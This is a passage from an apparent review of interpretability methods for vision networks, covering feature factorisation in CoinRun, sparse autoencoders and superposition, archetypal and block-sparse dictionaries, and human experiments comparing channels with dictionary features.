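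They also show that the group is only part of the mechanism. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% of that increase in failures, so a clear and verified group can account for less than half of a network's ability to detect an object. The edited network must still detect many buzzsaws in some other way. Repeating the procedure to find and remove further groups raised the figure to about 50% before other abilities suffered.

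Each group was nearly a single channel, so removing that channel would have had almost the same effect as removing the group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether NMF finds better units than the channels themselves.

#### Why optimised images failed

Beyond the first layer, optimising an image for this network gave only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers saw no noticeable improvement from varying the random shifts, penalising extreme colours, trying other objectives or optimising for NMF directions instead of channels. Retraining the network with randomly drawn game graphics, with noise or, briefly, with adversarial training didn't noticeably help either.

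They suggest that the game demands little visual skill. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels, because nothing else in the game looks like it. Such shortcuts work on game frames but respond unpredictably to the much larger range of images an optimiser explores. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't confirm it. Greater variety in the graphics should also have weakened the shortcuts.

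The researchers showed patches from the frames that activated each group most, instead of optimised images. They also made a version that chose the most activating frame separately for each position. This revealed that the coin group also responded to something else in the top left corner, where the game displays the player's speed as a shade of grey. A single set of examples for the whole grid could have missed this second response.

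#### Varied training and readable features

When the researchers trained a network on only 100 levels, its features became much harder to interpret. They proposed that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game, which would explain why the layer that detects objects was the interpretable one.

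They tested the idea with seven different numbers of levels, training two networks for each. Two researchers independently judged how interpretable eight groups from each network were. The table averages the results over the two networks and, for interpretability, over both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Groups judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
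| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so they differed in how well they performed on new ones. Readable groups became common at about the point where the networks stopped relying on memorised levels.

The judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the groups interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges were not told the number of levels but could partly infer it, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a smoother graph of its value. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate the trend. The researchers acknowledge all this and call the hypothesis highly unproven. The experiment can't separate variety from generalisation, since both increase together.

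### Comparing two networks

More recently, researchers have used factorisation to find out how two networks differ. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) factorise image patches with CRAFT's procedure, using ten groups per class. They then try to predict the strengths of one network's groups from the other network's activations, with a linear formula that uses as few channels as possible. If the predicted and actual strengths of a group correlate well, the second network also represents that feature; otherwise, the feature may be peculiar to the first.

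They tested the method on a difference they had created. Two ResNet-18s learned to recognise birds from photographs, some with a small pink square added. For one network, the square appeared in 70% of the photographs of the common eider, a duck, and so helped to identify it. For the other, it appeared in half the photographs of every species and so did not help. The first network developed a group for the square. When they predicted that group's strength from the second network's activations, the correlation with its actual strength was about zero. Other groups they checked were easy to predict.

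Between ordinary ImageNet classifiers, most groups had a correlation above 0.6. One exception was a ResNet-50 group for hands lifting a barbell. The closest match from a small vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer doesn't represent hands lifting weights, but a linear formula could also miss information that the transformer represents in a more complicated form.

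They then replaced a group's true strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. A poor prediction changed the outputs more than a good one did if the group was important, but made no difference if it was unimportant. A low correlation alone therefore does not show that two networks will behave differently. They also point out that the factorisation fits some networks better than others, so a group that looks unique may partly reflect a poor fit.

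Every method in this section, including k-means, describes activation vectors as combinations of a few stored directions. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, therefore treats extracting these groups as a case of dictionary learning. The dictionaries here have one to 50 entries for layers with hundreds or thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders usually learn more entries than the layer has channels.

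## Sparse dictionaries: many features, few active at each position

Researchers learn dictionaries with more features than the layer has channels because single channels are often hard to interpret. For example, unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Many channels are *polysemantic* in this way, and the leading explanation is superposition.

### Superposition

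Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels. Each feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across several channels, and the patterns overlap. For example, four channels can hold six features if each feature uses a different pair:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

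Each channel now responds to three features. If A is a cat face, B a fox face and C a car body, channel 1 responds to all three and is hard to interpret on its own, but the pattern across the four channels identifies the feature. The code only works when few features occur together. A and F together activate all four channels equally, but so do B and E, or C and D, so the pair can't be identified from the activations.

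*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the general hypothesis as three conditions: there are many more features than channels, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of channels, so a layer with 768 channels has room for a great many features. If the hypothesis is right, a low-rank method such as NMF can't list them all, and single channels are the wrong units to interpret.

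A polysemantic channel doesn't prove superposition, though. A layer with four features and four channels would also have polysemantic channels if every feature were spread over all four. Superposition requires more features than channels, and most of the evidence for that comes from sparse dictionaries themselves.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The network under study stays frozen. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common form. For an activation vector x,

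f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here f has one number for each feature in the dictionary, the columns of W_dec are the features' directions, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the two b's are learned offsets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

where the second term penalises activity, so most entries of f end up at zero.

In the four-channel layer, an encoder could give each feature a weight of ½ for its own two channels and −½ for the other two, with no offsets. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, the activations are (5, 3, 2, 0). The encoder computes (5 + 3 − 2 − 0) / 2 = 3 for A and 2 for B. The other four features get zero or less, which the ReLU turns into zero. The code therefore separates A and B, which channel 1 had added together. But if A and F both have a strength of 3, the activations are (3, 3, 3, 3) and the encoder returns zero for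 all six features.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its true strength is 3, the loss (3 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. A top-k SAE avoids this by training on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the k largest values of f and sets the rest to zero. The user controls the number of active features directly, but that number is the same for a patch of plain sky as for a crowded street.

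### A longer dictionary and a shorter list

An SAE makes the layer bigger before it makes it easier to read. Take a vision transformer layer with 14 × 14 positions and 768 channels, and a dictionary of 8,192 features with 32 active at each position:

| | Channels | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Items to interpret once | 768 | 8,192 |
| Values at one position | 768 | up to 32 |
| Values for one image | 150,528 | up to 6,272 |

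A sparse dictionary cuts the list of values for one photograph to about 4% of its former length, but it has more than ten times as many features as the layer has channels. At a minute per item, a person would need 13 hours to go through the channels and 137 hours to go through the features. Sparsity makes each position readable, but a whole photograph still has several thousand values, too many for anyone to read for every photograph, even though neighbouring positions often share features. A further step is needed to rank or group the features.

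Stevens and colleagues let the user mark patches of an image, such as those on a bird's wing. The program adds up the codes of those patches and shows the strongest features with example photographs. Adding favours features that cover a large area. For example, a sky feature with an activation of 1 at 100 positions totals 100, while an eye feature with an activation of 20 at two positions totals 40. Marking a small region avoids most of this problem.

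*Into the Rabbit Hull* instead ranks features by their effect on an output, multiplying each feature's average activation by its weight for that output, as ICE does for its groups. The ranking applies to a class over many photographs, not to a single photograph. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists automatic interpretation and dashboards that show all features at once as future work.

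### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1's curve detectors are a good test for SAEs because researchers had already studied them closely. These channels in mixed3b each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and some orientations seemed to have no detector. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers, using activation vectors from ten grid positions in each ImageNet photograph. Because the SAE processes each position separately, running it over the whole grid gives every feature a map at the layer's full spatial resolution.

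Most positions show background and have small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This saves computation, but the dictionary will tend to describe regions with small activations less well. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the 96 channels that come from 5 × 5 convolutions and had 768 features, eight times the number of channels.

Gorton then showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that had no channel of their own. The layer therefore distinguishes more orientations than its individual channels represent, which supports superposition fairly directly.

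The SAEs also split some polysemantic channels. A channel that responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature. Another channel, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the double feature got weaker and the single ones got stronger. This fits the suspicion, because describing one curve with two active features incurs a larger penalty than describing it with one. The change also shows that the penalty, which the researcher chooses, partly determines what counts as a feature.

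Features in mixed3b spread across the layer's branches (its parallel sets of convolutions), although Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one. In later SAEs trained on the whole layer, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weights on the 5 × 5 branch, and many were spread more widely. A dictionary for a single branch therefore can't separate features that overlap across branches.

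Gorton judged features from photographs at ten levels of activation as well as from optimised images, which guards against relying on extremes. But Gorton presents selected examples and doesn't claim to be systematic. Controlled trials are needed to test whether people generally understand features better than channels.

### Editing one feature at a time

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on randomly chosen patch vectors from layer 11 of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. The dictionaries had 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 channels. Each patch vector corresponds to a location in the image, so a researcher can switch off a feature in one part of the image and leave it on elsewhere.

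To edit a feature, they encode a patch, change the feature's value and decode the result. They then add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which the SAE had missed. Everything except the edited feature cancels, so the new vector is simply

x′ = x + (new value − old value) · d

Reducing a "blue feathers" feature from 3 to 0 subtracts 3d from the activation vector and leaves whatever the SAE failed to capture in place. A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't damage the network's other behaviour, so any change in output comes from the edit. But a successful edit can't show that the dictionary is complete, because the network still has the information the SAE missed.

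For a photograph of a blue jay, suppressing the feature changed a classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a beach scene, suppressing a "sand" feature at every position made a linear classifier relabel the sand patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while the other patches hardly changed. Both results are what we would expect from the features' names, but they are selected examples without success rates. The buzzsaw experiment in CoinRun, with 10,000 levels per network, is stronger evidence of the same kind.

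Stevens and colleagues also used the dictionaries to compare CLIP with DINOv2. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's pavements. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. They conclude that training with language gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. The difference is plausible, but a feature missing from one dictionary may still exist in the network, and another SAE trained on the same network might have found it.

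### Dictionaries for pooled vectors

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained SAEs on one vector per image, either the averaged channels of a ResNet-18 or the classification vector of a vision transformer. Each image then has one code to read instead of 196. But, as in CRAFT, the code has no positions, so it can't be drawn as a map.

Flovik therefore estimates each feature's location afterwards with Grad-FAM, a version of Grad-CAM that explains the activation of a dictionary feature instead of a class score. On a photograph of a golf ball, one feature's map covered the ball's surface and others covered parts of the club. The maps are as coarse as Grad-CAM's.

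SALVE then edits the network's last layer permanently. Let w be the weight from a channel to a class, c the size of that channel's entry in the feature's direction, and α the chosen strength. To suppress the feature,

new w = w · max(0, 1 − α · |c|)

With c = 0.5, the weight halves at α = 1 and reaches zero at α = 2. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature. The ResNet-18 had been fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Suppressing the network's main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. On a picture containing both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball".

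Suppressing a feature for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but hardly affected churches, probably because churches have other features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the tower feature had been making the network less likely to choose that class.

Flovik also calculates the edit strength α needed to cancel a class's score for a given photograph. A quick estimate divides the score (without its offset) by the sum of the channels' contributions, each multiplied by its |c|. Suppose two channels contribute 6 and 2, with |c| of 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate is 8 / (3 + 0.2) = 2.5. But the first channel's weight reaches zero at α = 2 and can't fall further, so cancelling the second takes α = 10. Because the estimate is only a lower bound, Flovik computes the exact value numerically as well.

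These edits show that the features matter to the network, but they provide little evidence that the SAE found better units than another method would have. Flovik also tried an edit that used no SAE and one that added an offset along the same SAE feature while the network ran, and both suppressed a class about as well. With ten classes, the dictionary also came close to one dominant feature per class, so removing a feature was much like removing a class. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, the classes shared more features and the side effects were larger.

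### A different dictionary from every run

A dictionary is hard to trust if retraining produces a different one. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each SAE four times on the patch vectors of DINOv2 and other networks, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, so identical dictionaries score 1. The results below are for DINOv2, with 2,000 features and 90% of the entries in each code at zero. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

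| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The top-k SAE reconstructs well, but its dictionary changes a lot between runs. Fel and colleagues suggest that an average score near 0.5 means roughly half the features reappear in another run and the rest are new. The average can't establish this, because it would be the same if every feature had changed by about the same amount. In one example, no feature in another run had a similarity above 0.58 to the second most important feature for "rabbit".

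Their remedy restricts where the directions can point. They first summarise the activation vectors by 32,000 cluster centres, C. Each direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction Λ:

D = W · C + Λ

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1, so every feature stays close to activations that real photographs produce. For example, with centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (3, 1), while (−1, 5) is possible only if the correction allows it.

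Stability rises to 0.927 with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the gain may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the paper's pseudocode, each direction starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start with the same dictionary.

A method could also return the same wrong dictionary every time, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the features match directions that the network is known to use. For each class, they found the feature most similar to that class's weights in the classifier's last layer. With 32,000 features, the average similarity rose from 0.31 with the top-k SAE to 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal SAE for a ResNet, and from 0.17 to 0.56 for ConvNeXt. Enlarging the ordinary dictionary from 512 to 32,000 features had not increased the similarity for ConvNeXt.

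In another test, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 and trained SAEs on the pooled activations, with one feature per possible object. The best feature for each object indicated whether it was present with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, against 81% for the top-k SAE. An accuracy of 81% is weak because, with 20 equally common objects, each appears in a fifth of the collages, so always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

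### Features tied to a position

Patch dictionaries preserve location, but a feature that is active at a patch doesn't necessarily describe that patch. *Into the Rabbit Hull* examines this with an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2's base model. The dictionary covers all 261 vectors of an image (256 patches, four registers and the classification vector). With eight features active per vector, an image has about 2,088 active values, and the reconstruction reaches an R² above 88%.

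Fel and colleagues looked for features that prefer certain positions by using entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activity is spread over the 261 vectors. A feature spread equally over all 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits, and one spread equally over a single column of 16 has 4 bits. Most features occurred almost anywhere. Some appeared only on the left or only at the bottom, and hundreds appeared only in registers, where they responded to properties of the whole picture such as motion blur or lighting. Three features, for left, right and bottom, were active across the entire dataset.

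A "left" feature takes up one of the eight slots in a patch's code but gives no information about what the photograph shows. Its entropy makes this kind of feature easy to find, so a display can filter it out. Removing such features from the network's representation would be harder, because DINOv2 carries positional information through all its layers. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8, and by the last layers the positional information had shrunk to roughly two dimensions.

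Another group, which the paper calls "Elsewhere" features, is active over most of the image except on the object. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of these was consistently among the three most important features. When the researchers removed the animal from the image, the feature vanished from the background too. They interpreted it as meaning roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". A heat map of where the feature is active can therefore give the false impression that the classifier relies on the background. To detect such cases, a reader needs a second map showing which parts of the photograph switch the feature off when covered.

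These features make it harder to read a patch's code as a list of what the patch contains. The dictionary's geometry also fits superposition imperfectly. Many directions cluster together instead of staying near right angles, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that each activation vector is a sum of blends of a few landmark points, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. They report that representing each patch as a weighted average of ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches about as well as the SAE did. They describe their evidence as compatible with this view, not as proof.

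### What the reconstruction leaves out

An R² of 88% leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, which could include something the network needs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, estimated how accurate a reconstruction has to be. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until R² fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. By these thresholds, the dictionaries above would be good enough for the first two tasks and borderline for depth.

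The comparison with rounding is only partly reassuring, because rounding adds a small error to every activation, whereas an SAE may reproduce common features well and omit a rare one completely. If the rare feature accounts for a thousandth of the variation, omitting it barely changes R², but it could still change the network's answer for photographs that contain the feature. Running the rest of the network on the reconstruction, as ICE does for NMF, tests for this directly.

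### From single directions to blocks

A larger dictionary improves the reconstruction, but partly by splitting features. Suppose two kinds of dog produce the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and only one feature may be active. If both kinds share a single direction, (1, 1), the best reconstruction of each is (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. A second feature lets the SAE give each kind its own direction, which reduces the error to zero. Such a split always lowers the loss, whether or not the network treats the two kinds separately, so the number of features is partly the user's choice. *Archetypal SAE* lists overly specific features among the known weaknesses of SAEs.

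Feature splitting is worst for properties that vary continuously. Two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), are enough to describe a curve's orientation, but an SAE with one active feature per curve must store a separate feature direction for each small range of orientations. Gorton's extra curve detectors may be a result of this kind of splitting.

*Structuring Sparsity*, a 2026 paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, introduced block-sparse featurisers, which divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. The encoder computes b coordinates for every block, keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the others to zero. Coordinates may be negative, so one axis could cover both black and white shirts. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the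 method to robots, points out that with b = 1 it is an ordinary SAE without the ReLU.

For a curve at 30°, a block of two directions has the coordinates (0.87, 0.5). The length of this vector, 1, shows that a curve is present, and its angle gives the curve's orientation.

#### Tests against sparse autoencoders

The researchers first tested the methods on artificial activations, which they made by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, while a top-k SAE recovered 53%. This test favours the block methods because the artificial data has exactly the form they assume.

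They therefore also trained on DINOv3's patch vectors and measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Some of those bits identify the active entries. Identifying 32 active features out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 2,048 blocks of four, identifying 8 active blocks takes about 73 bits, and both codes still specify 32 coordinates. The total number of bits was lower with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and lowest with two to four directions per block. When blocks had 16 directions, the average block effectively used only about three.

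For InceptionV1, one block with 16 directions responded to curves of every orientation. As the orientation changed, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. About 59% of its variation followed the full 360° turn, and 18% repeated every 180°, which may explain why some known curve channels also respond to curves rotated by 180°. *Structuring Sparsity* concludes that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the SAE. The block shows that one compact description exists, but InceptionV1's own channels are tuned to separate orientations, and later layers may well use them that way. A better test would be to edit the block and predict the effect on later layers.

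#### Reading a block

Because the featurisers train on patch vectors, they preserve location, and a display can show two things at each position. The length of a block's coordinate vector gives an ordinary heat map, and the coordinates themselves show how the feature varies. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) displays the three main components of these coordinates as red, green and blue. In one block, which covers the arches of viaducts and churches, the colour changes gradually from the foot of an arch to its top. Another block's activity followed the brightness of rendered scenes as an artificial sun moved.

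Blocks also gave smoother maps than single directions, and the best block for an ImageNet class usually detected it better than the best SAE feature. A block's three directions can hold more information than a single direction, so a block should have some advantage whatever it represents. The training also doesn't require a block to hold a single concept. If ears and fur nearly always occur together, putting them in one block frees a place for something else, and the reader would see two features as one. Goodfire's researchers don't expect blocks to be the right assumption for every kind of network.

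With 8 active blocks at each of 196 positions, the reader's list for an image shrinks from 6,272 single features to at most 1,568 blocks, though each item is now a coloured region of several dimensions instead of one number. That is still too many to show, so for a video of a wolf, Goodfire ranked the blocks by their average contribution to the reconstruction and displayed the top five.

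## Experiments with people: which views of a layer help

An optimised image or a dictionary feature is useful only if a person can learn something from it. Researchers test this by asking people to predict how a unit will respond to new images. These predictions can be checked, so they are better evidence than people's feeling of having understood.

### The forced-choice task

In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly excite a unit, and the other side shows nine that excite it least. Between them are two new photographs, one that excites the unit strongly and one that hardly excites it. The participant chooses the photograph that seems to belong with the strong examples.

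Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so the scores look more impressive than they are. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 60% of trials. This is only a rough guide, because people also act on hunches.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the task to compare optimised images with photographs. They tested channels from many layers of InceptionV1 and made the optimised images with the 2017 recipe. In the first experiment, ten participants were right in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples they were close to chance, so the two new photographs alone were not enough to identify the answer.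 When participants were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. With only one strong example and no weak ones, their scores fell to 64% and 73%. A single optimised image per channel, which is what many displays show, is therefore a poor guide even to extreme cases.

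Photographs were better in most layers, and also for channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others, although a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 23.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but participants can still choose correctly for the wrong reason. If all the strong examples show dogs on grass, a participant who thinks the channel responds to grass will often choose correctly even if it responds to fur. Optimised images that separate the two therefore gain little advantage in this task.

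### Covering part of a photograph

A test of causal understanding needs images for which the two explanations predict different activations. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made such images by taking a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covering part of it with a plain square. The square measured 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the area of a 224 × 224 image. They made two copies of each photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and the other with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to fur should choose a copy with the grass covered over one with the dog covered.

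The experiment used 18 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. Of the 323 crowdworkers who took part, the analysis included 50 for each kind of example, all of whom had passed attention checks.

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that mattered most to the channel. Every kind of example helped a little, and optimised images had no clear advantage. Some simple rules did almost as well without any examples. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied region.

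Careless answers are unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The task itself is part of the reason, since a square of fixed size can't always cover the feature neatly, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. Still, if optimised images isolate causes as well as their supporters claim, they should have shown an advantage here.

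This experiment also comes closest to testing whether people can tell where a feature is in a photograph. Participants saw no heat map of the channel, so they had to work out the location from the examples. A map would probably have made many of the choices much easier.

### Larger and newer networks

A network larger than InceptionV1 might have clearer channels, because it has less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images with text, and the others only on ImageNet.

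With photographs as examples, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network. It did not improve with more weights or more training data, and it was lower for ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers than for InceptionV1. Photographs again beat optimised images in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared them. They made no optimised images for the vision transformers because no generally accepted method existed. People did better with optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

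In most of the networks, a layer's depth was a poor predictor of how easy its channels were for viewers. The exceptions were the two networks trained on images with text, whose later layers were clearly easier than their early ones. The researchers also found no reliable relationship between accuracy and measures of spatial detail, such as whether a channel's map has one sharp peak, even though such a peak might be expected to help by giving the viewer a definite thing to find.

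The most important result came from a harder version of the task, which kept the same examples for ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on images with text but used new photographs with less extreme activations. In the first step, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile, which is still high, since only about 12,800 photographs in a collection of 1.28 million would activate the unit more. Yet accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

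A unit might respond to one thing at its maximum and to another slightly below it, which would make the examples useless. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because each unit's activations form a single smooth distribution without separate peaks. But cat faces and car bodies could produce overlapping ranges of activation that merge into such a distribution. Either way, people who see only a unit's strongest images learn little about its ordinary behaviour, as Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about extremes would suggest.

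### Channels against dictionary features

If many channels mix unrelated features, low scores may reflect a poor choice of unit rather than poor pictures. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared channels with dictionary features in three experiments. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the experiments and passed the checks. Each participant judged either channels or dictionary features in 40 trials, with a different unit each time.

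The researchers chose 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG-16. (They call them neurons.) For every channel they made a matching dictionary feature:

1. Find the 300 photographs that excite the channel most.
2. Factorise the layer's activations for those photographs into ten groups with CRAFT, which uses NMF.
3. Keep the group that is most often the strongest of the ten.

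If a channel responds to both cats and cars, for example, the factorisation may separate them into two groups. Participants then see photographs that strongly activate the chosen group instead of a mixture of cats and cars.

#### What they controlled

A feature could be easy to recognise but have no effect on the network, so the researchers estimated each unit's influence on the class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient. In ResNet-50, the dictionary features and their matching channels had about the same influence. In VGG-16, the dictionary features had slightly more.

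The second experiment dealt with a shortcut in the task. If the strong examples all show fish and the weak ones all show dogs, a participant can choose the new photograph of a fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales. The researchers replaced the weak examples with photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strong ones. Where they couldn't find enough, they used related classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. This worked for all but one unit, which they excluded. The third experiment applied the same control to VGG-16.

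| Experiment | Participants | Channels | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar classes | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar classes | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features were significantly easier to recognise in all three experiments. The control almost doubled their advantage in ResNet-50, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so the shortcut can't explain that advantage. By the rough formula for guessing, participants in the second experiment knew the answer for 70% of the dictionary features and 52% of the channels. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly removed the shortcut.

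#### Whether the advantage grows with depth

The experiments cover too few units per layer to give a useful accuracy estimate for each layer, so the researchers calculated the correlation between accuracy and depth. For dictionary features, the correlation was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For channels, it was 0.09 in ResNet-50 and 0.24 in VGG-16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that the advantage of dictionary features increases with depth.

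The direction is what we would expect if deep layers combine more features in each channel, but a significant correlation beside a non-significant one does not show that the two differ. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the correlations differ by about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet-50 and 1.0 in VGG-16, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A test that used the matching of channels and features might be more sensitive. Depth also accounts for only 12 to 14% of the variation between dictionary features, so many of them must be much harder or easier than we would expect from their depth.

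#### What the comparison covers

Each dictionary came from photographs that already excited one channel, and participants saw only one of its ten groups. The experiments therefore show that part of what a channel responds to is easier to recognise than the whole. They don't show that someone could read all ten groups, or a dictionary learned from a full layer, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work. Colin and colleagues chose NMF over sparse autoencoders, partly because it is more stable, so we can't assume the same advantage for the large dictionaries of the previous section.

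The choice of unit also changed the ranking of the two networks. With dictionary features, ResNet-50 was significantly easier than VGG-16, while with channels there was no significant difference. To look for a reason, the researchers measured how far each feature's direction d coincides with a single channel. For a layer with p channels,

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector. With four channels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16, so ResNet-50 spreads its features over more channels. The researchers take this as a sign of greater superposition, though, as with polysemantic channels, the spread alone doesn't prove it. In any case, tests of single channels may underrate a network that spreads its features, and the comparison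 of nine networks used only single channels.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested whether splitting a group again makes it clearer. They showed people five crops, four from one group and one intruder from another group of the same class. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts found it in 70.2% of trials with the original groups and 74.8% with the narrower ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For 37 lay people, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was just statistically significant. Both audiences also preferred the narrower groups, in 76% and 75% of choices respectively.

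### Scores that replace the participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic scores.

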